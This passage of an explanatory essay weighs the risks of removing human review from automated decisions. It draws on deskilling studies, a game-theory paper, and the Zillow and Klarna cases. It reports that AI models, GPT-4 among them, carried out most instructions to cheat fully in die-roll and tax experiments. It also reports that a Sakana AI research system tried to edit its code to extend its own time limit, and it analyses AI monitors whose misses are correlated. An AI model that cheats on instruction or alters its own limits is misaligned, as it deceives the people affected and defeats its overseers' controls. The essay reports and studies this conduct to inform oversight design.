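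The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

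The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are consistent with their detection rate having risen or fallen by nearly half.

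A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its withdrawal |
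|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones had well over a year to improve between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also doesn't rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the margin of error. A review published in October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence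 of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

Experiments show that even brief use of AI can affect later work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 585 people who worked through 11 fraction problems. About half of the people had an AI assistant. Everyone then attempted three more problems without it. People who had used the assistant got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. Among the assistant users, those who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints got 76%, but people chose how to use the assistant.

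The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems themselves, so part of this gap may come from their extra practice. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have tried less hard once the assistant was gone. The wider evidence is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Karny and others that found no later loss, and another in school mathematics in which an AI designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm.

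A manager may not notice that a person's skill has declined, because their work with AI help looks better than what they could do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. The first group's scores with AI help overstated what they could do alone.

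All of these studies concern people who used AI while still doing the task. None followed reviewers who lost the job and stopped practising, so the effect of removing them is unmeasured. The greater loss may come from people who never learn the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts loses the judgement that comes from writing them, but a new lawyer may never acquire that judgement.

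The World Economic Forum article and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend regular work without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The insurer's random sample would provide some of this practice, because the doctor decides each claim before seeing the software's answer. If the ten or so doctors who once checked every claim shared the 83 hours, each would get about eight hours of practice a month, though nobody has measured whether that is enough.

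### Informants who expect no human

Many automated decisions depend on information from people who want a particular result. A bank, for example, wants a high audit score whether or not its standards are high. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much a decision-maker can count on learning from such people. The decision-maker's guarantee is their worst result in any equilibrium, an outcome where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour. The paper concludes that full automation never gives the best guarantee, and that even a tiny share of human decisions can improve it.

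In a simplified example, an auditor asks a bank whether its standards are high and uses software to score the bank from 0 to 100. If "yes" earns a higher score, every bank will say yes, and the auditor learns nothing from the answer. If both answers earn the same score, a bank has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and may answer at random. An auditor who relies only on software therefore cannot count on learning anything.

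Now suppose a human decides 1% of cases. The human gives 100 to a bank whose standards are certainly high, 0 to one whose standards are certainly low, and something in between when unsure. The software gives one answer about 51 points and the other 50. Banks will use both answers only if both earn the same score on average, so the human's 1% of decisions must cancel out the software's small difference in the other 99%:

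0.99 × 1.01 ≈ 0.01 × 100

To cancel it, the human has to give 100 points for the answer the software scores lower and 0 for the other. The human will do this only if the two answers perfectly separate banks with high standards from banks with low ones. Any equilibrium in which banks use both answers therefore reveals each bank's standards.

The banks need not be truthful in the ordinary sense. In Iakovlev's simplest example, informants with good news report bad news and the others report good news. The principal can still interpret the reports because everyone uses the same reversed code.

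The software must also act on the answers without making one of them more attractive, which it can do if banks dislike risk. Suppose a bank values a score at its square root. A guaranteed score of 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0 are then both worth 5 to the bank, although the gamble averages 50 points. The software can offer the gamble to banks with high standards and the guaranteed score to the rest.

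The improvement can be small. In Iakovlev's example of a health insurer, the guaranteed payoff is 0.23 with some human decisions and 0.21 with no information from applicants. Full automation could earn 0.27, but only if applicants happened to answer helpfully.

The result assumes that informants lose nothing by giving an answer and care only about the decision, whatever the facts are. It also assumes that they know the software's rule and how often a human decides, and that the human draws the right conclusion from each answer. Iakovlev leaves out equilibria in which every informant gives the same answer, because human discretion cannot eliminate those. The principal can be sure of learning everything only when there are two possible facts, such as high or low standards. The paper is a mathematical argument and does not test whether real applicants behave this way.

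A more familiar reason to keep some human checks is that they deter cheating, as ordinary inspections do. If a false insurance claim gains somebody $500 and the fine for getting caught is $20,000, lying stops being profitable on average once inspectors catch about 2.5% of false claims. Inspectors who recognise every false claim they see need to check a random 2.5% of claims, but those who recognise only half need to check 5%. A small random sample therefore deters less cheating when reviewers have lost skill.

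### Instructions that nobody refuses

Delegating to a machine can also change what people ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 597 people privately observed ten die rolls. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number reported, so they could profit by lying. One group reported the numbers themselves, and three groups had a machine report for them.

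| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results were similar in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Similarly, an executive who tells an agent to reduce the cost of claims never has to ask anyone to refuse a valid claim.

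A human employee might also refuse a dishonest instruction. In further experiments in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They did not clearly ask the AI to cheat more, but human agents followed 42% of the instructions to cheat fully, while GPT-4 followed 93%. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4.

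An employee who carries out instructions can therefore act as a check even if reviewing is not part of the job. The stakes in the die-roll experiments were only a few cents, and companies have since replaced the models with newer ones that may refuse more or less often. Explicitly banning the models from misreporting the die rolls made them much less willing to cheat, especially when the researchers attached the ban to each instruction. But a company would have to write such a ban for every kind of task, and a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to write one.

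### Checks that fail together

Many companies replace a reviewer with a second AI model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If their misses are related, the share is

missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is each model's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With m at 10% and r at 0.6, 6.4% of harmful actions get past both models.

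A human could be a better second check than another model, even if the human is much less accurate. If each model misses 10% of harmful actions and the human misses 40%, for reasons unrelated to the first model's misses, only 10% × 40% = 4% get past both the first model and the human. With these numbers, the human is the better choice whenever the correlation between the two models' misses is above one-third.

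The Köbis experiments suggest that different companies' models can share a weakness. Researchers instructed four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to cheat fully. Three complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. If these rates apply to the same set of instructions, there were at least 73% with which all four models complied, so most of the cheating would have gone through even if every model had a veto. One human who complied with only 42% would have stopped more than half. However, the models were carrying out instructions, and they might be stricter if asked to check another model's work.

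Human reviewers can also make the same mistakes as a model. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the commands that got past the automated check usually got past the testers too. A person is more likely to catch what a model missed if they have information the model didn't have, for example because they can phone the customer or visit the building.

A fixed limit can also be independent of the model, as long as the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a research system from Sakana AI whose experiments sometimes ran past a time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. It could not have extended a limit enforced by a separate computer that it had no access to.

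### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, a US property website, also bought and resold houses. Algorithms helped set its offers, and property experts at headquarters vetted them. BloombergQuint reports that Zillow cut back on this vetting to send offers faster, which also reduced costs and helped it buy more houses.

In early 2021 Zillow's algorithms underestimated how fast house prices were rising, so its offers were too low to buy as many houses as it wanted. Parker and Putzier (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, report that the company responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to offer well above its algorithm's and analysts' estimates of what houses were worth. Its purchases rose from just over 3,800 in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 that quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021).

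Zillow (2021) reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter. Inman (2021) reported that the division containing the house-buying business lost $422 million in the third quarter. In November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees.

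If the whole $304 million came from houses bought that quarter, Zillow overpaid by an average of about $31,000 per house. A reviewer who prevented a tenth of that would have saved about $3,100 per house, enough to pay for many hours of checking, so by this estimate cutting back on vetting cost Zillow more than it saved.

But humans may have caused much of the loss. Executives overrode both the algorithm and the analysts by paying more than either recommended, and they might have done so however many analysts they employed. The Real Deal (2021), which blames hubris, notes that Zillow still used pricing specialists and that its competitors had long traded houses profitably with similar software.

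Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, instead said that house prices had proved much less predictable than the company expected. Bank of America examined more than 300 of Zillow's houses. In Austin, Zillow paid prices equivalent to a gain of 27% a year since the houses' previous sale, while the city's prices had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years (Fortune, 2021). This suggests that Zillow overpaid, but does not show whether the software or the executives were responsible. Comparing losses on houses where Zillow raised the algorithm's price with losses on the other houses would help to answer that.

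### Klarna's return to human service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced people who served customers directly, so its case is more about human service than human review. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

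In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's case is harder to judge than Zillow's because Klarna did not publish how much the lower quality cost it. Siemiatkowski's explanation may be correct, but the company was also preparing to sell shares in the United States and had reasons to reassure customers and investors. It is also possible that the AI handled simple questions well, so automating most chats was sound, but Klarna cut too many of the people who dealt with difficult ones.

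### Removals that went well

Public reversals are a poor guide to how often removing human oversight fails, because a company whose software works has little reason to say so publicly. Removal went well in some of the best-measured cases, including the car-parts retailer that blocked some of its merchants' overrides and the Swedish trial that dropped the second radiologist for most mammograms.

The retailer and the Swedish hospitals removed only part of the human role and kept a randomly chosen comparison group, so they could have noticed if results got worse. Zillow expanded its purchases before it knew what the houses would sell for. This contrast may make careful removal look better than it is, because organisations that agree to a trial may be better managed in other ways.

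### When a company can bring reviewers back

Klarna could restore human service fairly easily because many people can learn the job quickly, dissatisfied customers complain, and a company can usually correct a bad answer. Zillow could afford to stop buying houses because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments and could resell the houses it owned, but it could not recover what it had overpaid.

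Specialised work is harder to restore. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each check 200 cases a day. It automates the work, moves the reviewers to other jobs and trains nobody new. If 15% of them leave each year, about nine remain after five years. If the company by then handles 40,000 cases a day, up from 4,000, reviewing them all would take 200 people. The remaining nine could check 4.5% of cases, which is enough for a useful random sample but far from enough to approve every case.

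The nine would also be out of practice, and the work may have changed. If only AI has written and read the code for several years, an engineer who returns to review it must first learn how it works. Competition also makes it harder to bring back review, because customers may have become used to prices and delivery times that don't allow for it.

In some cases, nobody will ask for the reviewers back. Klarna's customers knew when they had received a poor answer, but a patient may not know that an insurer's refusal was wrong, and a rejected job applicant rarely sees who got the job. Restoring review also doesn't help people already harmed by an irreversible decision.

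A company can prepare for this before it removes any reviewers, by training a few new people each year and deciding what result would bring the reviewers back. The insurer could resume full review if its monthly sample of 500 claims contained more than 15 wrong refusals. If the error rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would trigger full review in about 5% of months. If the rate doubled to 4%, the first month's sample would trigger it about 85% of the time.
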